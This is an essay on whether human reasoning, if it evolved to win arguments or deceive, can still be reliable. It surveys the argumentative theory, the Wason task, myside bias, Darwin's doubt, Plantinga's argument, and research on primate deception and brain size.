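# Whether reasoning that evolved to persuade or deceive can still be reliable

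## The question and the concepts it needs

Reasoning is finding and weighing reasons to believe or do something. The intellectualist view, an old tradition with roots in Descartes and ancient Greek philosophy, holds that reasoning serves the person who does it by correcting their first impressions and so leading to better beliefs and decisions. A rival family of theories holds that reasoning evolved through dealings between people. On these theories, ancestors who were good with reasons left more descendants because they persuaded their companions, excused their own conduct, outwitted rivals or saw through lies. The best known of these is the argumentative theory. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication.

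A person can win an argument without being right. A barrister can win the acquittal of a guilty client, and a liar succeeds when the listener ends up with a false belief. If reasoning evolved because it helped people persuade or deceive, why should anyone trust its conclusions? The website Edge introduced its interview with Mercier, *The Argumentative Theory* (2011), with a summary by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: "Reasoning was designed by evolution to help us win arguments." The same doubt applies to this theory, since Mercier and Sperber reached it by reasoning and Haidt was arguing for it. In Scientific American's *Winning Argument*, a columnist jokes that one can tell a stubborn opponent, "You're not rational, you're argumentative," but the opponent can make the same reply.

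In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, the philosopher Diego Machuca states the difficulty in general form. Suppose someone argues that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, that false beliefs can serve those ends as well as true ones, and that nobody is therefore justified in believing human faculties reliable. That person relied on human faculties for both the premises and the inference, so the conclusion undermines the argument for it. Suppose someone else argues that true beliefs help survival more than false ones do, and that we are therefore justified in believing human faculties reliable. This argument is circular, because making it also requires relying on those faculties. Machuca suggests that suspending judgement may be the only rational response.

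The social theories are narrower, since they concern reasoning and not eyesight, memory or most unreflective judgement. People can therefore check much of their reasoning by other means, such as turning over a card or loading a bridge to see whether it stands. Some circularity remains, because somebody has to reason about how to run the check. But evidence can still bear on whether a faculty that selection shaped for social ends would draw good inferences, and under what conditions.

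### Five terms

Inference is any process, conscious or not, that produces new beliefs or expectations from earlier ones. Mercier's example is a pedestrian who sees a car coming fast and stays on the kerb without stopping to consider reasons. Reasoning is narrower and means reaching or defending a conclusion while representing the reasons for it. A shopper who compares prices and calorie counts before buying chocolate spread for the first time is reasoning, but is not reasoning when picking up the usual box of cereal.

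Sinan Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, calls the reasons in question "advertised" reasons, meaning considerations that people present, to themselves or to others, as good reasons, whether or not they are. These may have played no part in producing the belief, since people often make up their reasons afterward. The difference between inference and reasoning also limits how much is at stake, because people could still make the inferences needed to cross a road safely even if social selection had made reasoning entirely unreliable.

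A biological function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but their posture, with the whole sole on the ground, suits walking better, and Mercier and Sperber take this as strong evidence that walking is their main function. They likewise claim that reasoning may have had several useful effects but fits argument best. Some philosophers instead use "function" to mean whatever a part now contributes to the working of the whole. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) sets out several such accounts. The first, historical sense is the relevant one here because the dispute is about why reasoning exists.

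A by-product is an effect that a trait has but that selection did not favour. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) gives the examples of a lightbulb's heat and the whiteness of bones. A lightbulb's purpose is to give light, but it also produces heat. Bones are white because they contain calcium, which selection presumably favoured for strength.

A process is reliable if it tends to yield true rather than false beliefs in a given setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) includes an old comparison between a reliable belief and the reading of a good thermometer. The setting matters because a thermometer that works well in a kitchen may be useless in a furnace. Someone who reasons flawlessly from false premises will often reach a false conclusion, so the fair test of an inference process is whether it yields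 mostly true conclusions from true premises. Philosophers call a process that passes this test conditionally reliable.

### Why function does not settle reliability

Reasoning could have evolved to win arguments and still be a guide to the truth, because traits often do well at things that had no part in their origin. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and they later served for flight. Hands type very well, though typing played no part in their evolution. Even a by-product can be informative. The heart evolved because it pumps blood. Its beating sound, an example from *Function and Teleology*, does nothing to explain why animals have hearts, but doctors still learn a good deal by listening to it.

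It also doesn't follow that reasoning is reliable if it evolved to find the truth. Buss and colleagues give the example of moths, whose habit of flying toward light harms them around candles. A taste for fat probably once helped people get enough calories, but it now does harm where fat is plentiful. Truth-seeking reasoning might similarly go wrong in a courtroom or a laboratory, if those differ enough from the places where it evolved.

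The function of reasoning is still a useful clue to where it is reliable. Mercier points out that anyone who thinks a hammer is for driving screws can try it on a screw and drop the idea. A claim about what reasoning evolved to do can likewise be used to predict where it should work well and where it should fail. Whether it is reliable in any of those places still has to be tested.

### Four cases

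Reasoning includes production, which is finding reasons for one's own claim, and evaluation, which is judging reasons that others offer. The two may call for different habits. Mercier, in a 2016 review titled *The Argumentative Theory*, illustrates both with a couple, Sarah and Martin, who are choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Sarah prefers Soho, but Martin says the Brooklyn flat would shorten his commute. Sarah answers that it would lengthen hers, and Martin replies that she goes to work only twice a week while he goes every weekday.

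On Mercier's account, Martin did not need to foresee Sarah's objection. She might have raised any of a dozen others, and it was easier to wait for her to object. He also had nothing to gain by listing the merits of Soho. Mercier therefore expects people to be "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments. He expects listeners to be demanding but fair, because Sarah loses if a poor argument sways her or if she dismisses a good one. These are predictions of one theory, and they could fail. The distinction between producing and evaluating arguments is useful on any theory, because a person might be bad at one and good at the other.

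Company makes a further difference, since a partner can object and a sheet of paper cannot. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Alone | With others |
|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Sarah goes over the merits of Soho in her own head, and nobody objects. | Sarah puts her case to Martin, who picks out its weak points. |
| **Evaluation** | Sarah reads Martin's case in a text message while he cannot reply. | Sarah hears Martin's case, raises a doubt, and he answers it. |

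Reasoning might be reliable in some of these cases and unreliable in others. The easiest case to misjudge is evaluating an argument alone, because the evaluator may slip back into producing arguments. Sarah may think up a counterargument to Martin's message, hear no answer to it, and come away surer of Soho. A group may not provide criticism either. Mercier notes that when everyone in a conversation already agrees, they pile up arguments for their shared opinion without examining them closely, which is not very different from thinking alone.

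### The Wason selection task

To measure reliability, researchers need problems with indisputable answers. The most widely used is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In the version that HED's *Wason Selection Task* describes, the participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, B, 2 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that every card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four, without turning any unnecessarily.

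The correct answer is A and 7. A card breaks the rule only if it has an A on one side and a number other than 2 on the other, so the task is to find every card that might fit that description. The A might, because its hidden number is unknown, and the 7 might, because there could be an A behind it. The B cannot break the rule, because the rule applies only to cards with an A. Choosing the 2 is a tempting mistake, but that card fits the rule whatever letter is behind it, since the rule allows a 2 to appear with any letter.

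Most people get this wrong, though they do far better when the same logical form concerns beer and the legal drinking age, as in Language Log's *The Wason selection test*. The puzzle suits our question because an experimenter can give it to one person or to a group, count the correct answers and record the reasons people offer. But the letters and numbers on the cards don't matter to anyone, and a participant working alone has no one to persuade and no one else's claim to judge, so a wrong answer is evidence of unreliability in a rather odd setting.

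### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency, when searching for reasons, to find far more for what one already believes than against it. Many psychologists call it confirmation bias, though some reserve that name for faults in testing hypotheses. People can also fail to consider the other side without showing myside bias. Mercier and Sperber describe someone who remembers putting the keys in a trouser pocket and never thinks of the jacket. That person is trusting a memory and has not begun to reason. Giving a surprising claim less credit because it conflicts with well-founded beliefs is not myside bias either, and is often sensible.

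This trait is strange if reasoning exists to improve the reasoner's own beliefs. Mercier compared it to a square wheel in *Is my side* (Big Issue North, 2017), arguing that adaptations are often imperfect, but that it is surprising when an adaptation's regular features work against its purpose. Under the argumentative theory the trait is expected, because a speaker who wants to convince somebody needs reasons for only one side.

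The comparison is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Adaptations sometimes have regular features that hinder their function, because one trait has to fit with others. Buss and colleagues give the example of women's hips, whose width makes childbirth possible but reduces running speed. This is no reason to doubt that legs are for locomotion. Myside bias could be a similar drawback, but a defender of the intellectualist view would then have to say what the compensating benefit is.

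### Three routes from social success to good inference

Selection for social success might still have produced good inference in at least three ways. Each depends on an assumption that could be false.

Persuaders and deceivers may need to know the truth to succeed. A forager who wants to send a rival away from a fruit tree has to know where the tree is and work out what the rival already believes. Selection for deceit would then favour accurate inference. This argument fails if success depends on knowing the audience and hardly at all on knowing the subject, because selection would then favour accuracy only about other people's minds. It also fails if speakers who sincerely believe a falsehood persuade as well as those who know better. And if Mercier is right that speakers can leave the testing of their arguments to the listener, they have little need to get things right beforehand.

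Myside bias is a particular problem for this route. Dogramaci distinguishes manipulating listeners, which means getting them to believe whatever suits the speaker, from spreading what the speaker already believes. A manipulator needs accurate private beliefs about the world as well as a story to tell listeners, but a speaker with a myside bias argues for what they already believe, which may be false.

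The second possibility is that listeners keep reasoning reliable by checking what they are told. Mercier and Sperber argue that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit, and that listeners who believed everything would soon be worse off for listening. Listeners therefore exercise epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms that filter out false or harmful information. One of these mechanisms is coherence checking, which tests whether a message is consistent with itself and with what the listener already believes. A speaker facing such listeners does best to give reasons that stand up to inspection, even if the speaker cares only about winning.

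This route to reliability depends on the quality of the listeners. If they cannot tell good reasons from bad ones, or if they defer to charm or rank, the speaker has no incentive to find good reasons. Coherence checking can also fail, because listeners with false beliefs will accept falsehoods that fit those beliefs and reject truths that do not. A person thinking alone has no audience, so this route offers them at most the memory of past objections, which Mercier credits with making later reasoning somewhat more balanced.

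Finally, the ability to argue may be general enough to serve other uses. Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning rests on a specialised mechanism that produces intuitions about whether a reason supports a conclusion. Because people can argue about anything, this mechanism has what they call "virtual domain generality". People could then check a proof in geometry using an ability that evolved in disputes over food or blame, and their success in geometry would be a by-product.

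This fails if the generality is an illusion and people reason well only about social matters, which is one reason the contrast between the letter cards and the drinking-age cards has attracted so much attention. It also fails if the bias persists when people use reasoning for other purposes. Haidt, introducing the Mercier interview, allowed that people can put their argumentative abilities to other uses, but added that even then reasoning "shows the marks of its heritage" and leans toward confirming the reasoner's own ideas. Finally, a mechanism that applies to every subject could be wrong about every subject, so someone who relies on this route still has to explain why intuitions about which reasons support which conclusions should be sound. The natural explanations are that speakers needed the truth or that listeners would not accept less.

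## Does natural selection favour true beliefs? The debate since Darwin

An older dispute is about whether natural selection favours true beliefs at all. Alfred Russel Wallace and Charles Darwin, who discovered natural selection, both had trouble fitting the human intellect into their theory because of its capacity for abstract thought.

### Wallace's problem and Darwin's doubt

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace started from a principle he shared with Darwin, that selection improves an organ only as far as the improvement helps its owner survive, and never in preparation for later needs. By Wallace's figures, the brains of foraging peoples were on average at least five-sixths as large as those of Europeans, while apes' brains were barely a third of human size. Wallace believed that foragers had little more use for intellect than wolves or foxes do, so he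 considered their brain "an organ quite disproportionate" to their needs.

Wallace thought that natural selection could have produced justice and benevolence, because a tribe whose members dealt fairly with one another would be stronger than its rivals. But the ideas of number and form behind arithmetic and geometry have nothing to do with how people treat each other, and he could see no use for them in early human life. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as a breeder guides the development of dairy cattle.

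The argument from brain size was weak even then. SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection*, an entry in an index of Victorian periodicals, summarises a reviewer's retort that elephants and whales have larger brains than Cuvier or Napoleon, whose large heads Wallace had cited. Wallace's picture of foraging life was also wrong. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), quotes an anthropologist's account of Yanomamö men hunting an armadillo. They recognised an active burrow by the insects around its mouth, smoked it with material from old termite nests and sealed the other exits. When their digging failed, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened from above to learn where to dig.

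Foragers clearly need to make difficult inferences about causes and places. This makes Wallace's problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because foraging doesn't require theorems about prime numbers.

On 3 July 1881, Darwin wrote to the philosopher William Graham, who had argued in *The Creed of Science* that natural laws imply purpose. Darwin rejected the argument but admitted to an inward conviction that the universe was not the result of chance. He then described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals were "of any value or at all trustworthy", and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

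Later writers often took this to mean that Darwin doubted every human belief. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, argues from Darwin's letters and autobiography that he doubted only abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs and beliefs based on intuition without evidence. Later that summer Darwin told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he put little faith in the intuitions of a mind that had developed, "as I cannot doubt", from an animal's. This shows that he did not doubt everything, because he was still sure that the human mind had evolved.

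Graham was not persuaded by even the narrower doubt, as he explained in a reply written before 5 August 1881. He argued that people's ability to reason also developed from that of animals, and nobody distrusted it on that account, so there was no reason to distrust the faculty that supplies intuitions. One possible answer is that bad inferences about prey and weather made our ancestors less likely to survive, while wrong hunches about cosmic purpose never did. That answer assumes that selection weeds out bad inference, which philosophers later disputed.

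### Quine's reassurance and Stich's objection

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave the best-known statement of that assumption in 1969. Creatures that always go wrong in their inductions, meaning their inferences from past cases to new ones, "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Quine was thinking especially of the sense of similarity. He calls it an animal endowment, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), and presumes that natural selection produced it, so far as it fits the regularities of nature. An animal that falls ill after eating a red berry could group berries by colour or by which side of the bush they grew on, but only grouping them by colour is likely to keep it alive.

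In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* (1988), Richard Feldman rejects the "tempting" argument that, since true beliefs help survival more than false ones do, evolution must have given humans reliable, and therefore rational, ways of forming beliefs. He also faults some of the philosopher Stephen Stich's earlier criticisms of the argument.

In 1990, Stich objected that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success." His *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes an experimenter who gave laboratory rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterwards, though the food had not harmed them. Rats in the wild probably fall ill for many reasons, so a rat that always blames the last unfamiliar food may be wrong more often than right. But it still avoids poison, so the habit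 spreads. Stich's point was that evolutionary theory alone cannot guarantee that most human beliefs are true, though he did not conclude that most are false.

The slogan about reproductive success is a poor argument for that conclusion. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths compare having true beliefs to the way certain frogs signal by waving a hind leg instead of calling. A biologist can ask whether leg-waving spread because predators do not hear it or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream. But asking whether it spread because it works beside noisy streams or because it increases fitness makes no sense, since working beside noisy streams is how it increases fitness. Likewise, being true may be how beliefs increase fitness. Boudry and Vlerick (2014) also reject the slogan in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*.

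If two sets of beliefs produce exactly the same behaviour, selection cannot favour the true set over the false one. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, accept this but argue that it is a mistake about probability to conclude that true beliefs are no likelier to evolve than false ones. Similarly, a low barometer reading is no further help in predicting tomorrow's rain once someone knows that a storm is coming, but it is still useful to someone who doesn't know.

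True beliefs can spread even when selection acts only on behaviour, if they make good behaviour more likely. Suppose an animal survives with probability 0.9 if it behaves well and 0.1 if it behaves badly, whatever it believes. Suppose also that true beliefs lead to good behaviour 80 per cent of the time and false beliefs 20 per cent. An animal with true beliefs then survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one with false beliefs with probability 0.26.

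### The cost of missing a predator

A better argument for Stich's side is that some errors do more harm than others. An animal hears a rustle. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 99 units of fitness; if it flees and there is no predator, it loses 1. If the probability of a predator is *p*, staying has an expected loss of 99*p* and fleeing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so fleeing is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

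Suppose that predators cause 2 per cent of rustles, and that an animal loses 1 unit when it flees needlessly and 99 when it stays and meets a predator. Over 1,000 rustles, an animal that always flees loses 980 units, while one that always stays loses 1,980. Selection therefore favours the animal that always flees, even though 98 per cent of its flights are mistakes.

An animal that runs at every rustle, when only 2 per cent are caused by predators, need not hold a false belief the other 98 per cent of the time. It might believe each time that a predator is there, or it might correctly judge that the chance is 2 per cent and run anyway, as a person buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Both beliefs lead to the same behaviour, so on these figures selection would favour neither.

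The difference appears when the possible losses change. Suppose the animal has found the only water for miles, and a needless flight now loses it 10 units. Fleeing is worthwhile only if the chance of a predator exceeds 10/109, or about 9 per cent. The animal with the accurate estimate stays and drinks. The one that believes there is a predator still runs, and over 1,000 rustles it loses 9,800 units, when it would have lost 1,980 by staying. A creature that uses the same belief in many decisions, as people do, therefore has more to gain from an accurate estimate and a separate rule for acting on it. A simpler animal whose possible losses vary little from day to day may do well enough with an alarm that is usually wrong.

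Even that alarm is useful only if it responds to predators. If the animal could distinguish predators from wind without error, it would save all 980 units, so selection favours better detection until the improvement uses more than it saves. Better detection can take a lot of energy. Wilkins and Griffiths note that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. They propose that evolved minds obtain "as much relevant truth as they can afford" and tolerate only the errors they must make to get it. Roche and Sober also show how organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none.

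This answers the objection that selection acts regardless of whether beliefs are true, but it does not show that those beliefs are reliable. On this definition, an alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 still counts as tracking the truth, because its function is to detect predators. The amount of truth an animal can obtain with the resources it has varies from case to case, and is sometimes very small.

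### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the doubt to attack naturalism, by which he chiefly means the view that there is no God of the traditional kind. In his argument, N stands for naturalism, E for the claim that human cognitive faculties arose through the mechanisms that current evolutionary theory describes, and R for the claim that these faculties are reliable, so that the great bulk of human beliefs are true. Pr(R|N&E) is the probability of R given N and E. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines the argument much as follows.

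1. Pr(R|N&E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N&E therefore has a defeater for R, which is a reason to stop believing it, and nothing cancels this defeater.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for everything else the person believes, since those beliefs all come from the same faculties.
4. N&E is one of those beliefs, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to give it up.

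Wollen uses the example of a clock to explain what a defeater is. Someone reads the time as half past twelve, and a trustworthy friend then mentions that the clock stopped three months ago. It may be half past twelve, but the clock no longer gives any reason to think so.

Plantinga supports the first premise by considering how beliefs might relate to behaviour. They might have no causal connection with it, or be side effects of whatever causes it. They might cause behaviour through their physical form in the brain rather than their meaning. They might also cause harmful behaviour or helpful behaviour. Plantinga argues that reliable faculties are unlikely in each case, even when beliefs cause helpful behaviour. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who wants a tiger to eat him but whose false beliefs always lead him away from tigers. Plantinga also imagines people who believe that every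 tree is a witch-tree. They are wrong about every tree they see, but they climb trees and gather fruit as well as anyone.

One reply, from Law (2012) in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, is that selection could favour true beliefs even when their meaning has no effect on behaviour, provided that there is a conceptual link between what people believe and what they tend to do. Suppose a brain state counts as the belief that water lies to the south partly because it sends thirsty people south. Selection for brain states that send thirsty people toward water would then also be selection for true beliefs about where the water is. This argument depends on a theory of belief that Plantinga need not accept.

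Fitelson and Sober's main reply to the case of Paul is that selection acts only on variants that actually occur. Machine guns would help zebras against lions, but no ancestral zebra had one. Plantinga has to show that whole systems of useful false beliefs existed in ancestral populations, not just that they are conceivable. Fitelson and Sober cite Jerry Fodor's lecture *Is Science Biologically Possible?* in support. The witch-tree example also seems less troubling on inspection. The believers have a false theory of trees, but they act on their beliefs about where each tree stands and whether it will bear their weight, and those beliefs are true.

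The second premise may be even weaker. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it should not conclude that the pack was faulty. People who accept evolution may have other grounds for trusting their faculties, and Plantinga assumes that they have none. Saying that the probability is unknown does not help the argument either. Few people could estimate the probability of special relativity given that birds fly, and this is no reason to doubt special relativity.

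Fitelson and Sober also reject the third premise, because a reason to doubt that 90 per cent of one's beliefs are true is not necessarily a reason to doubt that half of them are. They prefer to divide R into separate claims about how reliable people are on each subject. Even an excellent theory could then make it improbable that all the claims are true. If it gave each of 100 independent claims a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them were true would be only about 0.37.

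In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded an error in a preliminary argument that naturalism is probably false given that human faculties are reliable, but maintained that his main argument was unaffected. The preliminary argument treated the reliability of human faculties as almost certain and gave naturalism and theism comparable starting probabilities. If those are 0.5 each, and reliability has a probability of 0.1 under naturalism and 1 under theism, then its overall probability is only 0.55. In a forthcoming article, *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, Gary Neels argues that Plantinga's other views restrict how he can interpret the probabilities in the main argument, so that it applies less widely than he claims.

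The general argument fails, mainly because it gives no good reason to move from a low or unknown probability to giving up R. A narrower version is harder to dismiss. Wollen mentions the philosopher Thomas Crisp, who argued in 2016 that abstract theorising about remote matters had no bearing on survival in the Pleistocene, so nobody can say how likely it is that evolution made people good at it. Wallace and Darwin had a very similar worry.

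### Which beliefs does selection vindicate?

Wilkins and Griffiths consider each kind of belief separately, asking whether there is a "Milvian bridge", a link between truth and evolutionary success that makes it reasonable to accept the beliefs that evolved faculties produce. The name comes from the Battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true.

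They find such a link for common sense, which includes beliefs about one's own body, other people and nearby objects. People who are wrong about these things waste effort or come to harm. The link for science is indirect, since no ancestor gained anything from true beliefs about quantum particles. But scientists defend their methods and conclusions with data and arguments, which other people can examine with their everyday faculties. If those faculties are trustworthy, people can also use them to find the faculties' own faults, as when they discover a visual illusion.

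Wilkins and Griffiths find no link between evolutionary success and the truth of moral beliefs. Darwin supposed that people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees would think it a sacred duty for sisters to kill their brothers. The usual evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs do not include any advantage from detecting objective moral facts. This is a problem for people who believe in such facts, but not for those who think moral judgements express commitment to a norm.

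Religious beliefs fare worst, because most believers do mean to describe something real, and the leading evolutionary explanations would work equally well if every religion were false. Some of these explanations apply the predator calculation to religion: people see an agent behind a storm because overlooking a real agent used to be more dangerous than imagining one. In others, religious belief holds a group together or shows membership in it. Wilkins and Griffiths add that there may still be good reasons for a belief that are independent of its evolutionary origin.

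Sorting beliefs by subject is useful but rather coarse, because how a belief brings success seems to matter more than what it is about. How good a hunter someone is, or how likely they are to recover from an illness, is an ordinary question of fact. Yet people tend to hold flattering views of themselves and their prospects, and in a 2009 review Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett judged this the most plausible case in which selection had favoured false belief directly. If confidence itself brings rewards, a flattering view can help someone succeed whether or not it is accurate.

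### Pinker's answer to Wallace

Pinker explains mathematics and philosophy as by-products of abilities that evolved for survival. On his account, human ancestors survived by working out causes, cooperating and sharing what they knew through language. They could invent a new trap in an afternoon, faster than animals and plants could evolve defences. This way of life selected for intuitive ideas about objects, places, forces and other minds, which people then applied to new subjects through what Pinker calls metaphorical abstraction.

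Ordinary language contains many traces of this process. A messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a traffic light goes from green to red. Patterns of inference carry over as well as words. If a parcel has moved from one town to another, it is now in the second and no longer in the first, just as a book that Michael has given to Lisa is now hers and no longer his. Someone who can follow an object through space can therefore reason in the same way about a variable that changes its value. Pinker cites children's errors, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", as evidence that the process is still active, because children could not have copied them from adults.

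He also thinks Wallace overrated this capacity. In most times and places people have counted "one, two, many", and their intuitive physics resembles the medieval theory that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Modern science required long effort and unusual institutions. Universities, for instance, must teach people not to defer to a department head about a theory, although deference and polite agreement come naturally in small societies.

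This is a plausible explanation of how foragers' descendants could do mathematics at all. It does less to show that such reasoning is reliable, because a borrowed pattern gives true conclusions only where the new subject has the same structure. The medieval theory of motion, for example, extended everyday experience with pushing things, and it was false. Fitelson and Sober make a similar point about inference in general. *Modus ponens*, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", may work as well for quantum physics as for avoiding tigers, but there is no guarantee that every useful habit will transfer.

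### Beliefs that pay through other people

The case for true belief is strongest where people act on their own beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks a river is shallow gets wet or drowns, whatever other people believe. But if the same person accuses a rival of stealing meat and convinces the others, the rival loses a share and the accuser may gain one, whether or not there was a theft. If the accuser gains 10 when a false charge succeeds and loses 40 when the others expose it, the accuser gains on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. The facts of the theft affect the result only to the extent that other people can discover them.

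A social function therefore weakens the link between truth and success without necessarily breaking it. It also allows perception and private inference to be dependable while communication is less so, as Sperber has claimed. Wilkins and Griffiths allow for beliefs that evolved to promote solidarity, but regard them as secondary. They argue that useful false beliefs can evolve only in minds that already track the truth, just as harmless insects can evolve the colours of poisonous ones only where there are poisonous ones to copy.

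That is a good reason to think that people have many true beliefs, but it does not show that selection shaped reasoning to produce true beliefs. Wilkins and Griffiths need reasoning to be reliable, because they defend science by appealing to the data and arguments that scientists offer one another. A person's ability to cross a river using common sense is no evidence that people judge such arguments well.

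## Social intelligence, manipulation and the origin of argument, 1976 to 2001

Wallace had asked why foragers would need such large brains. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked a similar question about monkeys and apes, and answered that they needed their intelligence to deal with one another.

Humphrey began with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors to American scrapyards to find parts of the Model T that never failed. They found that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered cheaper ones. Humphrey thought natural selection was at least as economical. Yet apes in laboratories solved problems that took real reasoning, and he had never heard of a wild ape doing anything comparable to get food. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play.

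Chimpanzees do have techniques, such as fishing for termites with a stick. But when the researcher Geza Teleki tried it, he could not work out beforehand which probe to use, where to push it in or how to twist it. He learned by copying an experienced old chimpanzee called Leakey. Humphrey concluded that getting food depended mostly on knowledge, which an animal can pick up from its elders. He thought the same of human foragers, but this is less convincing because the armadillo hunters in Pinker's account were plainly working things out as they went.

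Humphrey used to worry that laboratory monkeys in bare cages had nothing to occupy their minds. Then one day he noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents in a mock fight and a female sidling up to a male who was grooming another, and he realised that the monkeys had each other to think about. A social animal gains from keeping its group together and also from outmanoeuvring the other members. It has to judge what they will do from evidence that is ambiguous and soon out of date, and its own actions change the situation. Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player has to look ahead through the possible replies to each move.

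Social problems also get harder over time. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if animals that outwit their rivals have more offspring, the next generation will contain cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He thought it would probably stop when social disputes took up too much of the day, since an animal that spends the morning socialising has to be twice as productive in the afternoon.

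Humphrey defined intelligence as changing one's behaviour on the basis of "valid inference from evidence". By that definition, animals that compete in intelligence are competing in valid inference, so social selection produces good reasoning almost automatically. But whatever helps an animal outwit its companions will spread, and Humphrey did not show that this is always valid inference.

He did expect social thinking to mislead people into treating things as if they could respond like a social partner. People bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler who has lost on red keeps betting on red, as though the roulette wheel would eventually give in. One of Wason's participants, asked to discover a mathematical rule, protested that rules are relative and that the participant would be right if participant and experimenter changed places. Sometimes the mistake is productive,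 because a gardener's plants and a potter's clay do respond to treatment. These are anecdotes, and the gambler's error has other explanations, but they suggest that reasoning that evolved for social life should be least reliable about things that can't be persuaded.

### Deception and brain size in primates

Humphrey gave sympathy a large part in social life, while the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten paid more attention to intrigue. The idea that primates became intelligent by manipulating one another came to be called Machiavellian intelligence. Byrne and Whiten asked experts on many species for records of tactical deception, in which an animal benefits by using an ordinary act in a way that another is likely to misread. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a well-known case in which a chimpanzee heard a challenger approaching noisily from behind and worked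 his lips until his fear grin had gone before turning round.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared records of deception with brain measurements (for 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*). They found more deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in monkeys and apes, after allowing for how much observers had studied each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne explained that a successful deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including their kin, their past friendships and fights, and perhaps what they know.

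A later analysis gave less support to the link between neocortex size and deception. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3 according to whether they form coalitions, share food and care for one another's young. More cooperative species deceived more often (p = 0.010 for free-ranging animals). Once the analysis included cooperation, relative neocortex size made no significant difference (p = 0.20). Both studies rely almost entirely on anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson stress, so neither result is secure.

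Their explanation for the link with cooperation is a simple model. Helping a partner costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help in return, but they help open cheats by mistake in a fraction *s* of meetings. Deceivers also never help, but they pay a cost *d* to hide it, and cooperators fail to see through them with probability *q*. A deceiver among cooperators therefore receives help in *q* + *s* − *qs* of its meetings, and does better than the cooperators if

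*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*.

With McNally and Jackson's values of *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, and an assumed *d* of 0.1, a deceiver who succeeds 80 per cent of the time earns 1.16 against a cooperator's 1, so deceivers spread. Open cheats then replace them because they don't spend effort on hiding, and cooperation collapses. If deception succeeds only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.8 and deceivers cannot spread. Deceivers and cooperators can coexist only if deception succeeds less often as it becomes more common, for instance because victims learn to spot it.

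Byrne and Corp's result was part of a larger claim that social life drove the growth of primate brains. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar had compared 38 genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in the diet made no difference. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 species and found nearly the opposite. Fruit-eaters had 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after adjusting for body size (KPBS, 2017), and neither group size nor mating system explained the differences between species. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien points out that fruit is patchy and seasonal and often has a protective skin, so getting it may take more thought. It also supplies the energy a large brain needs. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating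 the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, likewise found that brain size was linked to diet and range, with little sign of a link to group size, but their results changed with the dataset even when the species were the same.

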